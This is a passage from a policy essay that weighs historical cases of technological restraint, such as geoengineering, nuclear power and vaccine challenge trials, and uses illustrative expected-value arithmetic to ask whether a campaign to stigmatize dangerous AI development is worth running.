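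Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, though he says many need much more study. Most of the 17 or so examples in his essay have little to do with stigma. Investors in England avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Cost and safety worries ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

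On a generous reading, stigma helped in three or four of the examples. The best candidates are biological weapons, attempts to use the weather as a weapon, and the many national nuclear programmes that governments abandoned. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive dust, may be a fourth. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped them even though an attempt at a treaty had failed. Maas likewise attributes only a few cases to concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure.

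AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for more demanding cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which someone could have expected a large gain from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that its researchers have investigated and eleven more that seem plausible:

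| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Public opposition, accidents and regulation |
| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards |

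These are rough estimates, and critics of each technology would dispute what the world lost by going without it. But moral disapproval played a part in all three cases, which makes them better evidence for stigma than most of Maas's examples. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests that a drug company that infected volunteers against the rules might not have survived the scandal.

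For nuclear power and vaccine trials, disapproval worked through officials who could refuse permission. AI Impacts points out that regulators take the blame when they approve something harmful, but rarely when they block something useful. Shame helped create and maintain the rules requiring permission, but it did not have to work on every company separately.

Restraint in geoengineering research depended more on stigma alone. Scientists proposed geoengineering in 1974, and for about three decades most researchers avoided the subject. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and the number of papers soon rose more than twentyfold. Disapproval among scientists can therefore hold back a small field, but one respected scientist may be able to end that restraint. AI research already employs too many people for researchers to avoid the subject in the same way.

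AI Impacts has a larger doubt about its own cases, because it is unclear who would have received the gains. A faster vaccine would have saved many lives, but the manufacturer might not have sold many more doses. So the temptation anyone resisted may have been much smaller than the benefit to society. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep a large share of the value they create.

Both collections also select on the outcome, so they show that restraint is possible when a lot of money is at stake, but not how often it happens. Maas lists conditions that seem to have helped, including a long development period with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in control, and public aversion. He finds these conditions weaker or absent for AI.

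Restraint in one country may not help much either. No American nuclear plant begun after 1978 entered service until 2023, but France kept building reactors in the 1980s and 1990s. With most technologies, fewer installations mean less danger, so a partial retreat still helps. AI Impacts warns that this may not hold for AI if a single powerful system could endanger the whole world. In that case, even a norm as strong as the one against nuclear power would be too weak.

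These cases should make a campaigner somewhat more hopeful about slowing AI development, especially if a regulator can refuse permission, but they give much less reason to expect that shame alone could stop every leading developer.

### Is a campaign with poor odds worth running?

A campaign can be worth the money even if its chance of success is low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign costs 1 unit and success would be worth 20. The campaign breaks even at a 5 percent chance of success, because 5 percent of 20 is 1.

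A campaigner who has read only about successful norms might put her chance of success at 50 percent. Her expected gain is then 10, or 9 after costs. If she reads about the failures and lowers her estimate to 10 percent, the gain falls to 2, or 1 after costs. The campaign is still worth running if she has no better use for the money.

But she probably has other options. Suppose that lobbying for inspections of large computing centres would bring a net gain of 3. At a 50 percent chance of success, the stigma campaign is three times as valuable as the lobbying, while at 10 percent it is only a third as valuable. If she can pursue only one, the failures should change her choice.

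This calculation assumes that a failed campaign only loses money. A campaign can also partly succeed, provoke a backlash or attach the stigma to the wrong thing. The next table, again with invented numbers, adds these possibilities one at a time, so each row includes those above it.

| Outcome added | Break-even chance of full success | Net value at 10% | Net value at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success, worth 20 | 5% | 1 | 9 |
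| 20% chance of partial success, worth 5 | 0% | 2 | 10 |
| 15% chance of a backlash, costing 10 | 7.5% | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 10% chance of stigma on the wrong target, costing 10 | 12.5% | −0.5 | 7.5 |

Even partial success would justify a campaign to stigmatize dangerous AI development, and past campaigns have often achieved it. According to Scharre and Lamberth, governments had destroyed or given up more than 53 million antipersonnel mines by 2022. The United States never joined the ban on cluster munitions, but it changed its policy on them. Such gains can be temporary. In 2014 the United States promised not to use antipersonnel mines outside the Korean peninsula, but it reversed its limits on mines in 2025.

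A defeated proposal can also make later ones easier to imagine. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the American plans of 1946 to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international organisation. The plans failed, and some researchers think they looked unfair to the Soviet Union because they would have locked in an American lead. They still widened the range of ideas people now consider for AI, and some researchers have revived the idea of international control. This benefit is hard to measure, and campaigners should be wary of counting every defeat as a useful contribution to debate.

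A backlash may leave a campaigner worse off than if she had done nothing. Foreign pressure strengthened the supporters of whaling in some countries, and American politicians could come to treat resistance to AI regulation as a test of loyalty in the same way. Opponents can also use shame, as an American technology think tank did in early 2016 when it gave its annual "Luddite Award" to the people who had warned that AI might threaten humanity.

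The 1986 Chernobyl accident shows how stigma can fall on the wrong target. AI Impacts argues that the disaster was a good reason to design reactors responsibly, but that much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power. People who consider nuclear power unsafe would not call this a mistake. Still, campaigners cannot assume that the public will blame the activity they want to stigmatize. After an AI accident, people might shun the company that reported it, and other companies would learn to keep quiet. People might also turn against useful medical software while laboratories continued to train larger models.

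Once these harms are included, the fall in the chance of success from 50 to 10 percent does change whether the campaign is worth trying. Failed norms can therefore both lower the estimated chance of success and show how much damage an unsuccessful campaign can do.

Some advocates think success could prevent human extinction, which would make a campaign's financial cost almost irrelevant. A backlash would still matter, because it could make extinction more likely. Suppose a successful stigma would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and a backlash would raise it by 2. With a 10 percent chance of success and a 15 percent chance of backlash, the campaign would lower the risk by 0.7 points on average. If the chance of success were only 2 percent, it would raise the risk by 0.1 points on average. The campaign would break even at a 3 percent chance of success, but that figure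 depends on the chance of a backlash, which is just as hard to estimate.
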